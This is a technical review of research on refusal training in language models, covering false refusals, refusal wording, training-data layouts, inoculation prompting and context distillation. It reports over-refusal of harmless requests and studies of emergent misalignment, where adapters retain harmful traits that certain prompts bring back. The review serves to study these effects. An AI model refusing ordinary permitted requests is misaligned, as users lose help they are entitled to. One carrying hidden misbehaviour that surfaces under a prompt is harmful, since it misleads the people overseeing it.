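Kim and Kim think that stock refusals teach the model to react to surface cues, such as the word "kill", whatever the context. If 256 harmful requests all get much the same opening, the model can predict that opening from a few alarming words. A response such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" depends on the request from its first word, and after naming the subject the model can still either help or refuse. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama trained on reasons alone began with "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity" and gave instructions. The Llama trained on refusals with reasons apologised and advised care with balloons.

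One test of this explanation measured which parts of a harmless prompt most affected the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response. Across 79 safe XSTest prompts, the most influential part for the Llama trained on refusals with reasons was an isolated risky word in 48 cases and a meaningless fragment in 24. For the Llama trained on reasons alone, the most influential part was meaningful in 78 cases.

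Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every response in the reasons-only data lowered compliance with safe XSTest prompts from 71 to 44 per cent, almost as low as with a stock refusal, even though the phrase doesn't refuse anything. So the refusing words are only part of the problem. Any fixed opening seems to give the model something it can attach to surface cues. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different ones raised compliance from 39 to 55 per cent, still well below the level reached by leaving the refusal out. This improvement agrees with Labunets's finding that varied openings spread out the training signal.

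In the most direct test, Kim and Kim made five versions of the data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the responses to the roughly 51 harmful requests containing that word included a stock refusal, and the rest gave reasons alone. They tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. Putting refusals on the "shoot" requests cut compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88 to 72 per cent and left compliance roughly unchanged for most of the other words.

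This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 50 prompts per word, the drop for "kill" from 82 to 76 per cent is only three prompts. Compliance with "money" prompts fell from 60 to 36 per cent when the refusals were on "money", but it also fell to 42 per cent when they were on one of the other words. So most of that drop didn't depend on the word "money" in the training data. The experiment supports both a link to specific words and some general effect of stock refusals.

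Refusals in safety examples can make a model answer fewer safe prompts even without training. Kim and Kim put two safety examples into the prompt of a pretrained Llama that had not been fine-tuned. The model answered 81 per cent of safe XSTest prompts when the examples gave only reasons, and 52 per cent when they also contained a refusal.

### The same rules in four voices

Wording also affects how much refusal a small adapter learns. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 130 examples each: 70 refusals of direct harmful requests, 30 refusals of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) and 30 harmless examples. Another model wrote the responses from the same set of safety rules, in one of four styles:

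- **Rules.** The response cites safety rules in the usual assistant manner.
- **Creed.** The response presents refusing as part of the assistant's moral identity.
- **Creed with self-description.** Twenty of the harmless examples give way to ones in which the assistant describes its nature and its commitments.
- **Direct.** The response keeps the commitments, drops the talk of identity and is shorter and more decisive.

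Before training, three instruction-tuned models refused an average of 56.0 per cent of the 320 harmful requests in HarmBench. Training with the rules raised the average to 59.4 per cent, with the creed to 62.7, with the creed and self-description to 60.4, and with the direct style to 75.1. The direct style produced the highest refusal rate on all three models.

Zhang presents this as evidence against the idea that models become safer when refusal is part of their identity. It is decent evidence against the strong version, because the direct style did better with no identity language. It doesn't show which feature of the direct style helped, since length, tone and decisiveness changed together. More refusal on HarmBench may also reflect a general increase in refusals. On copyright requests, the direct-style Gemma sometimes asked the user to supply the text instead of refusing cleanly, which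 Zhang reads as a sign that refusal had spread too far. Kim and Kim's results also suggest that a flat early refusal is the kind of wording that leads to false refusals.

### Why ordinary examples may fail to protect lookalikes

A refusal example affects requests that aren't in the training data because all requests share the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a training step on request x carries over to request x′ using a similarity, K(x′, x), which is the dot product of the two requests' gradients. For the first token, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x).

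We can extend this to a whole dataset if we simplify the model's choice to refusing or complying. Let s(x′) be the model's score for refusing x′, so that a higher score makes a refusal more likely. One training step over the data then changes the score by about

Δs(x′) ≈ η [ Σₓ (1 − p(x)) K(x′, x) − Σ_z p(z) K(x′, z) ]

- x runs over the refusal examples and z over the examples with helpful answers.
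- p is the model's current probability of refusing a request.
- η is the learning rate.

The first sum raises the score for refusing x′, and the second lowers it. When the data contains only refusals, the second sum is empty, so the score keeps rising for every request with any positive similarity to the training requests.

Suppose x′ is the question about killing a Python process, and it has a similarity of 0.8 to each of 100 refusal examples, which the model currently refuses 5 per cent of the time. Their total push towards refusing x′ is 100 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 76. If the data also includes 10,000 recipes and essay questions with a similarity of 0.1 to x′, which the model refuses 0.1 per cent of the time, they push back with a total of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1. A harmless example matters only if it resembles x′ and the model might well refuse it. A single harmless "kill" question with a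 similarity of 0.8, which the model refuses half the time, pushes back by 0.4, as much as 4,000 of the generic examples.

Lu and colleagues measured the similarities among 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests while fine-tuning models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Harmful requests and lookalikes were very similar by this measure throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently doesn't teach the model to separate the two.

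### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

If this account is right, harmless examples should work best when they closely resemble the refusal examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after removing the harmful part. For example, the trigger for a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office is a request about how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the triggers and kept only those it would also answer.

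They first took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refused 3.6 per cent of the triggers, and trained it on refusals only. It then refused all of the triggers and 96 per cent of loose rewrites that kept little more than the general subject, such as a question about obtaining documents from an office. When they added ordinary data and gave it most of the weight, the model refused 71 per cent of the triggers and 45 per cent of the loose rewrites. The ordinary data reduced refusals most for the requests least like the harmful ones, as the formula would predict.

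They then compared two sets of harmless data to pair with the same refusals: about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 248 matched examples built from the triggers. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, except in the last row.

| Test | Starting model | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general chat) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
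| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard lookalikes | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused, average of three sets | 83.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The matched data caused far fewer false refusals with about a ninetieth of the examples, but let more harmful requests through. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, with false refusals averaging 67 per cent for the generic data and 28 per cent for the matched data. In Xue and colleagues' figures, the trained Llama refuses more than the starting model on all five tests, which contradicts their statement that matched data brings false refusals below the starting model's level.

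It is strange that the model trained with generic data refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems, since that data included 22,000 ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues also used Alpaca, with 20,000 examples, and saw no effect that large. Xue and colleagues weight the two parts of the loss separately, so their refusals may have counted for much more than their share of the examples. They attribute the improvement on technical tasks to words like "drop" and "inject", which are dangerous in some contexts and routine in database work. That may explain the SQL result, but school mathematics has few such words. A model trained on harmful requests and Alpaca may instead tell them apart by almost any difference, including style, and then treat unfamiliar requests as harmful. Using harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones would rule out most of those shortcuts.

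A further comparison supports closeness as the cause. When the harmless data came from progressively looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21 to 55 and then 60 per cent, so the loosest rewrites did no better than Alpaca. Harmful compliance on one test, SORRY-Bench, also fell from 8 to about 4 per cent as the rewrites got looser, so close matches do make the model somewhat less safe.

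Xue and colleagues don't say whether they trained adapters or all of the model's weights. The argument about similarity applies to both, but the size of the effect could differ for adapters.

### Spillover from one topic to others

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse only one kind of request. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. To generate the refusals, they gave Qwen each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, then used a separate classifier to check the response.

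Qwen at first failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts, about 20 per cent of the total. Retrying repeatedly with stronger instructions reduced this to 79. The missing prompts matter because they may well be the ones the model is least inclined to refuse, and the formula gives such examples the most weight.

Training on the completed set of political refusals, with no helpful answers, had these effects:

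- Refusal of harmful political prompts rose from 9 to 85 per cent.
- Unsafe responses on three broader safety tests fell from 26 to 0.1 per cent.
- False refusals on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 per cent, or from 5 of the 250 safe prompts to 185.

The second result probably doesn't mean that learning to refuse propaganda made the model safer in general. The third result shows that the model also refused three-quarters of harmless lookalikes, and a model that refuses that often will do well on harmful requests too. López-Ávila and colleagues say that they can't separate a general gain in safety from over-refusal. Since the data contained only refusals, the experiment partly repeats the refusal-only baseline, on a single topic and with about 40,000 examples.

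Refusal can spread to other harmful topics without spreading to everyday requests, though. Kasliwal and colleagues' main method changes a small selection of the original weights instead of training an adapter. After they used it to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse requests about crime, the model refused 95 per cent of a set of mostly hateful requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 76, and 97.5 per cent of a set of requests mostly about sexual content, up from 67.5. It refused only 2.6 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions. Unlike XSTest's safe prompts, these instructions didn't resemble harmful requests, so we can't infer from this figure how the edited model would do on XSTest.

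Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that refusals on different topics rely on many of the same weights. For each topic, they picked the 20% of candidate weight columns that seemed to matter most for refusal. The average overlap between two topics' selections (columns in both divided by columns in either) was 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of that size. But they used the same stock phrases to locate the columns for every topic, which would raise the overlap even if the topics had less in common.

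### Harmless examples near the boundary

To keep refusals on one topic, López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of political requests on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92 to 88 per cent. The model stopped refusing 443 harmless requests and 64 harmful ones, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 64 are.

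In a separate comparison, false refusals on XSTest were 15 per cent when the harmless answers came from another dataset and 5 per cent when Qwen had written them itself. For harmless examples, the training penalised any departure from the starting model's probabilities, and answers in Qwen's own style are probably closer to the behaviour it was supposed to keep. López-Ávila and colleagues warn that some of their datasets differ in more than one respect, so the comparisons don't isolate a single cause.

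### How many refusals are enough?

The usual rule of thumb comes from 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, which suggested that a few hundred safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones were enough to make a model much safer, and that adding more led to false refusals. Lu and colleagues summarise the rule as a percentage of the data: with about 5 per cent refusals, a model often responds safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

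Their own rerun, with 1,000 refusals, came close to that. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B resisted more than 75 per cent. False refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose above 20 per cent. Resistance and false refusals increased together during training, so stopping earlier would have reduced both. In the early and middle parts of training, the 1.5B model also had about a 10 per cent chance of refusing an ordinary question about what happens when a hurricane forms.

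Refusals of harmful and harmless requests needn't increase at the same pace. Kasliwal and colleagues used LoRA-trained copies of Gemma 3 4B to compute a weight change that makes the model refuse more, then applied it at several strengths. At strength 1.0, the model refused 47 per cent of harmful health requests and 4 per cent of harmless ones. These figures rose to 89 and 40 per cent at 1.5, and to 99 and 89 per cent at 2.0. On the topic of hate, the model still refused only 4 per cent of harmless requests at strength 2.0, and 24 per cent at 2.5. The experiment varied the strength of a finished weight change rather than the number of examples, but it suggests that false refusals can stay low and then rise quickly, at a point that depends on the topic.

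No single number or share of refusals seems safe across studies. Zhang's adapters trained on 100 refusals with only 30 harmless examples, and the versions written as rules barely refused more than their starting models. Kim and Kim used 20 per cent refusals, and Llama's false-refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 20 to 61 per cent depending on the wording. The generic dataset of Xue and colleagues appears to have had the smallest share of refusals and by far the most false refusals. Starting models, loss weights and training length all differed, so these comparisons don't show how the causes rank. They do show that advice such as "add 5 per cent refusals" is poor unless it also describes the refusals and the harmless examples used with them.

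### Does the order of training matter?

Some models also learn to refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals. For example, a model should say that it can't have a fictional person's phone number, whereas it should protect a real person by declining to give out their private number. The two refusals may be worded almost identically.

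Son and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on safety refusals and knowledge refusals, one after the other. When safety came first, the models refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When the order was reversed, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their other abilities.

Safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap inside the models. The directions that separate refused from answered prompts for each kind had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A simple classifier trained on activations to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues think safety training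 can suppress answers in general when knowledge training follows it.

The datasets may provide a simpler explanation. The safety stage used FalseReject, a collection designed to reduce false refusals. Models that finished with it would have trained last on answering harmless requests, while those that finished with the knowledge data would have trained last on saying that they don't know. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the experiment with safety data that contains only refusals. The runs may also have changed every weight in the models, so two adapters trained one after the other might not depend on order in the same way.

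## Why would a learned refusal outlast the system prompt and the filters, and when would it not?

A chat model generates a response y with probability P(y | s, x, W′), where s is the system prompt, x is the request and W′ is the model's weights, including any adapter. A filter acts only on the request or the finished response. Deleting the system prompt or the filter doesn't change W′, so whatever the adapter learned about refusing is still in place.

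Removing a filter doesn't change the model's response probabilities for a request that used to get through, because the model doesn't read the filter. Long conversations are an exception, because what was a block notice earlier in the conversation may now be an answer. But the requests that the filter used to stop now reach the model too, and the system's past answers don't show how the model will handle them. A developer who relied on the filter for some topic may have trained few refusals on it.

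Unlike a filter, a system prompt is part of the model's input, so removing it can change the model's refusals even though the weights stay the same. A learned refusal should survive if training linked it to something that remains in the input, such as a request for counterfeit money. It may disappear if training linked it to the wording of the prompt.

### Three layouts of training data

Refusal examples can appear in the training data in at least three ways:

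- All the refusals appear without a system prompt.
- The refusals appear under many different system prompts, and so do the helpful examples.
- The refusals appear only under one fixed safety prompt, and the helpful examples lack it.

A toy model shows what each layout should teach. Let the log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying) be

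c + a·h + b·g

Here h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and g is 1 when a given system prompt is present. We fix c at −4, so the starting model refuses 2 per cent of all requests. We then train a and b from zero until the log-odds on the refusal examples reach +4, a refusal rate of 98 per cent, so training has to add 8 to the log-odds in total. Each refusal example raises a if the request is harmful and raises b by the same amount if the prompt is present.

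| Where the refusals appear | Added by the harmful request | Added by the prompt | Harmful requests refused without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 8.0 | 0 | 98% |
| 100 different prompts, each with its own b | 7.9 | 0.1 | 98% |
| One safety prompt only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| One safety prompt only, with harmful requests answered when it is absent | 0 | 8.0 | 2% |

If the fine-tuning data has no system prompts, the model can only link refusal to the request. If a single safety prompt appears with every refusal and never with a helpful answer, it predicts refusal perfectly, so relying on it lowers the loss just as well as relying on the request. If the data also contains harmful requests that get an answer when the prompt is absent, harmfulness alone no longer predicts refusal, and the model links refusal entirely to the prompt. With 100 system prompts instead of one, each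 appears in a hundredth of the refusals, and the model's link between refusal and each prompt is a hundredth as strong.

The 50 per cent figure assumes that both cues are equally strong. If harmfulness were twice as strong a signal inside the model, the model would still refuse 92 per cent of harmful requests without the prompt. Chat models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before adapter training, so the real figure could be well above half. The toy model also refuses half of the harmless requests that arrive under the safety prompt, because its training data included no examples of answering a harmless request under that prompt.

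The toy model leaves out combinations of cues. Suppose every example has the same safety prompt, whether the response refuses or helps. The prompt then doesn't predict whether the response refuses, so b should stay near zero. But a real network could still learn to refuse only when a harmful request and the prompt occur together. The loss wouldn't penalise this, because no training example has a harmful request without the prompt.

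A safety prompt used during fine-tuning can also keep the adapter from learning much from refusal examples. If the prompt already makes the model likely to refuse, each example produces only a small gradient. The model may then stop refusing when someone removes the prompt, because the adapter hardly learned to refuse at all. This looks the same as when an adapter has learned to refuse only with the prompt present.

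### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses prompt-dependent learning. The trainer adds an instruction to the data that asks for an unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, half with Spanish answers and half with French ones. With no system prompts in the data, the model answered general chat requests in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish half carried the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and the French half had none, the model reliably answered in French. Putting a prompt on the French half instead made it answer in Spanish.

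This matches the layout with one safety prompt, with Spanish in place of refusal. A parallel paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reports a similar result. A model was trained on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brevity. Without the prompt, it was almost as playful as after ordinary training but showed almost none of the brevity.

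Tan and colleagues suspect that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less, which is the small-gradient effect again. The prompt's meaning mattered in their tests on insecure code. A prompt that described the code's hidden flaws prevented wider harmful behaviour, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not prevent it.

An adapter can retain a learned trait that rarely shows until a particular prompt brings it out. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on five sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical or legal advice. Training on such data can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Every training example included the prompt "You are a malicious,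 evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2 per cent of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the malicious prompt restored. Some of that increase may come from the model simply following a prompt that asks for malice, but less direct prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

Other evidence suggests that the model also learns less of the trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that the protection partly persists even when the inoculation prompt is present at test time. If the model had fully learned the trait but showed it only when given the prompt, restoring the prompt should bring the whole trait back. Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that vary with the data.

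A prompt's wording doesn't reliably show whether it will bring a hidden trait back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before the response under many different prompts. Prompts whose activations resembled those from training tended to bring back more of the misalignment, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.77 for a 14-billion-weight one. Similarity of wording and meaning predicted less, at 0.67 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues don't claim that the similar activations cause the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially made token as the gate, but replacing the token with English synonyms, or negating the instruction, often still produced the misaligned behaviour. A refusal tied to a safety prompt might likewise reappear under a system prompt that looks quite different.

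### Can an irrelevant prompt have the same effect?

Training with a fixed prompt can weaken a trait under other prompts, even if the fixed prompt is unrelated to the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and then tested them under other prompts. The irrelevant prompts moderately or strongly suppressed at least one trait in five of seven setups. One setup was inconclusive, and in the other, which used Spanish answers in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Each data point came from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

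The toy model leaves out this combination. The irrelevant prompt appeared in every training example, so it couldn't help predict anything, yet the models' new behaviour often depended on it. In some setups, even swapping one neutral prompt for another between training and testing weakened emergent misalignment. So a developer who trains all the refusals and helpful answers under one system prompt can't assume that the refusals will be as strong without it.

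Varying the wording of the prompt usually weakened the link between the prompt and the trained traits. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of versions of an inoculation prompt instead of one, the wanted traits mostly came back, though the unwanted ones often did too. That would be a reason to vary the prompts when training refusals. But variety may not be enough if every example has a system prompt, because the special markers around the prompt stay the same. Riché and Warncke warn that traits can become tied to those markers, which disappear when the system prompt is removed. Including some refusals with no system prompt should help.

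Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, come closest to a controlled comparison of the layouts. They trained LoRA adapters in six setups where most examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, for instance French text in capital letters. The other 5 per cent were clean examples that showed only the wanted trait. The researchers kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples and varied the prompts on the clean ones:

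- With the inoculation prompt on the clean examples too, the unwanted trait leaked the most, on average, into tests that didn't ask for it.
- With one neutral prompt on the clean examples, it leaked less. Poetic style was an exception, where leakage rose.
- With many different prompts on the clean examples, it leaked least.

Contrasting examples evidently strengthen the tie to the prompt, as the toy model predicts. The tie was also easy to weaken by mistake, since leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues included some examples of the unwanted trait without the inoculation prompt. Adding clean examples with the prompt had little effect on leakage. If refusal works the same way, a developer who wants refusals to outlast a safety prompt should include some refusal examples without that prompt, and needn't worry much about helpful answers that appear with it.

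None of these experiments trained refusals, and their data differs from most refusal data in what the request tells the model. In the Spanish and French data, both halves asked the same kind of question, so only the prompt could tell the model which language to use. Dymkiewicz and colleagues likewise built their clean and mixed responses for the same requests. Both setups correspond to the last row of the table, where the request doesn't help the model choose between responses. In most refusal data, harmful requests differ from harmless ones, so the model has a second cue that remains when the prompt is removed. Refusals should therefore depend less on a safety prompt than these results suggest, unless the data also shows the model answering harmful requests when the prompt is absent.

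### Context distillation

Context distillation has the opposite aim. It trains a model to act without a prompt as it acted with one. A teacher model reads the system prompt and the request, a student model reads only the request, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student is often a copy of the teacher. In the version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the loss for a response of T tokens is

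(1/T) Σₜ KL( P_student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_teacher(· | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

averaged over requests x and over responses y that the student writes itself. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

Suppose a response can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher, with a safety prompt, gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, and the student, without it, gives 0.05. The divergence at the first token is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10), or about 2.0. It falls to zero as the student's probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.90. The student can learn this without generating "Sorry", because the loss also includes the probabilities of words it didn't generate. In practice, Ye and colleagues compare only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so a refusing word has to be among them to count.

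The student is trained without the prompt, so its new behaviour can't depend on the prompt being there. The training examples have the same layout as refusals with no system prompt, except that the targets come from a prompted teacher instead of a written response.

Ye and colleagues trace the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022). Earlier versions trained the student on a fixed set of responses, usually the teacher's, and used the divergence in the other direction, which penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. Ye and colleagues object that the student is never trained to continue its own text, and that a small student may spread its probabilities over more options than it can handle. In their version, published in February 2026, the student writes the responses and is penalised for text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

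They tested it with a system prompt for safety, but the task was to decide whether a text was offensive or hate speech and explain the answer, not to refuse requests. The prompt instructed the models to consider context, tone and several points of view. They trained each student for 50 steps on batches of 128, with a frozen teacher of the same size, then tested it on 500 texts without the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

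| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Earlier context distillation | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

All the distilled models did better without the prompt than the untrained models did with it. This is good evidence that training can store a prompt's effect in the weights, but the table probably overstates the size of that effect. Ye and colleagues averaged each student's three best checkpoints, which favours the trained models. Llama 3.2 3B's score of 30.7 per cent is also worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required format. If so, much of its improvement would come from learning the format.

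A model that learns to recognise hate speech hasn't learned to decline a request for it. The objective would apply to refusals unchanged, but this test doesn't show how well refusals would transfer or how many false refusals would result.

### Restoring a prompt that the model has absorbed

In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *When Context Returns* that giving a model back a prompt it was trained to absorb often does harm, although it should make no difference if the model has absorbed the prompt. They applied Ye and colleagues' method to 14 combinations of model and task, covering medical questions, hate-speech classification, text games and mathematics. In 8 of them, restoring the prompt (or the hints that served as one) lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been correct without it.

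The largest drop on the question-answering tasks was for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Before training, the model scored 60.0 per cent without the system prompt and 73.2 per cent with it. After distillation, it scored 74.8 per cent without the prompt but only 65.3 per cent with the prompt restored. With the prompt, it got 15.7 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without it wrong. Hate-speech classification scores changed much less. Three of the four models lost about 1 point or less, and the fourth gained nearly 4.

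Wang and colleagues blame the objective, which trains the student only on inputs without the prompt. The student's behaviour with the prompt also changes, because the weights are shared, but the loss doesn't control how. They added a second term to the loss that penalises any difference between the student's probabilities with and without the prompt. On the medical questions, this cut the share of overturned answers from 15.7 to 1.6 per cent and raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3 per cent. It reduced overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations.

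The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run, and training updated all the models' weights instead of an adapter. In the games and mathematics tests, the models sampled their answers at random, so some correct answers would have turned wrong on a second attempt anyway. The medical and hate-speech tests don't have this problem, because the models always chose the most likely token.

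Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals either, but their result is a reason not to assume that the effects of a learned refusal and a safety prompt simply add together. A model that learned to refuse without a system prompt hasn't been trained to combine the two, so restoring the prompt could in principle make its refusals worse.

### PsychoSafe: a refusal style in a rank-1 adapter

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained refusals explicitly to make a long system prompt unnecessary. They wanted a model to refuse requests about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence in a supportive way, suggest a calming or self-help step, and refer the user to outside help. They tried a detailed system prompt for Qwen 3.5 27B and, separately, a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained without that prompt on 7,019 harmful requests and refusals.

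The researchers wrote 14 responses by hand and matched them to the requests by topic. Another model then wrote reasoning that led to each response. This wasn't context distillation, because the refusals didn't come from the prompted model.

They tested both versions on 500 new requests from the same five topics, once with a one-line prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and once with the long prompt. Another model judged the responses.

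| Model and prompt | Refused | Referred to outside help | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one-line prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 |
| Starting model, long prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 |
| With adapter, one-line prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.37 |
| With adapter, long prompt | 99.8% | 99.1% | 3.38 |

The adapter learned the refusals and referrals so thoroughly that the long prompt made almost no difference, as we would expect from refusals trained without the prompt. Barmina and colleagues point out that the narrow training data could also explain this, since a model that has memorized 14 responses leaves little for a prompt to change. The lower relevance scores support this explanation. The model often gave generic crisis advice that didn't fit the user's situation, and sometimes treated victims or witnesses as if they were planning a crime. The starting model with the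 long prompt gave better refusals than the adapter did.

Results from wider tests conflict. On 403 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, the adapted model complied with none when it had no system prompt, while the starting model complied with 17.1 per cent. But on the unsafe half of XSTest, again with no system prompt, the adapted model refused only 17.0 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for the starting model. Barmina and colleagues attribute the low figure to topics outside the training data. That doesn't explain the SORRY-Bench result, because that test also goes well beyond the five training topics. Different judge models scored the two tests, so the results may conflict partly because the judges differed in what they counted as a refusal.

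The adapter's data contained only refusals, yet false refusals on the safe half of XSTest fell from 13.2 to 3.6 per cent. Kasliwal and colleagues saw false refusals rise with refusal-only data. If the XSTest scores are right, training the adapter made the model less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests outside the adapter's topics.

The system prompt also still affected refusals on XSTest. With the long prompt, the adapted model refused 26.5 per cent of the unsafe requests and the starting model refused 78.5 per cent. With no prompt, the adapted model refused 17.0 per cent. The adapted model could refuse requests on the topics it had trained on without the long prompt, but this didn't extend to other harmful requests.

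## What happens in tests when the system prompt or filter is taken away?

A clean test would be to train an adapter on refusals, hold its weights fixed, and measure refusal rates with and without a system prompt and a filter. None of the studies here varies the adapter, the system prompt and the filter in one experiment. Barmina and colleagues came closest, because they tested a rank-1 adapter and its starting model under a short and a long system prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues tested refusal-only adapters without guardrails and found that they refused at least 93 per cent of harmful requests. Most other evidence comes from complete chat models, whose developers mixed refusal training with much other training.

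### Removing the system prompt from a chat model

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues ran XSTest on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, once with its original system prompt and once with none. They also tested Mistral 7B with and without a guardrail prompt from its developer. Each model had the same weights in both runs and always output the most likely token, so the differences come from the prompt. Neither model used a separate adapter. The table includes only full refusals.

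| Model and requests | With system prompt | Without | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safe | 38.0% | 14.0% | −1.3 |
| Llama 2, unsafe | 99.5% | 97.5% | −1.6 |
| Mistral 7B, safe | 9.6% | 0.8% | −2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, unsafe | 87.5% | 23.5% | −3.1 |

When the system prompt was removed, Llama 2 still refused 35 of the 250 safe requests, down from 95, and Mistral refused 2, down from 24. On the 200 unsafe requests, Llama 2's refusals fell from 199 to 195 and Mistral's from 175 to 47.

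The simplest explanation is that Llama 2 had learned to refuse and Mistral mostly hadn't. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) reports that Llama 2's developers trained it for safety with fine-tuning, human feedback and context distillation. After Röttger and colleagues reported Mistral's unsafe answers, its developer described the model as intentionally unmoderated and offered the guardrail prompt as a moderated alternative. But Mistral refused almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with no system prompt, so it must have learned some refusal too. Llama 2 is also ten times larger and had a different prompt, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training.

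The percentages understate how much Llama 2's prompt mattered for unsafe requests, because a model that already refuses 97.5 per cent of them has little room to refuse more. Log-odds, the scale used in the earlier toy model, correct for this, and the last column shows how far they fell when the prompt was removed. On this scale, each prompt had about the same effect on unsafe requests as on safe ones, and Mistral's prompt had about twice the effect of Llama 2's. These figures are rough, since Llama 2's 99.5 per cent depends on a single request that it didn't fully refuse, and Mistral's 0.8 per cent depends on two that it did.

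Llama 2's remaining refusals were also uneven across topics. When the system prompt was removed, refusals of requests for definitions, such as "What is LSD?", fell from 10 of 25 to 1. Refusals of requests that mention violence in a harmless setting, such as a game or a film, fell only from 24 of 25 to 15. The model would now explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft, but it still declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers. The weights alone seem to produce refusals on a narrower range of subjects than the weights and prompt together.

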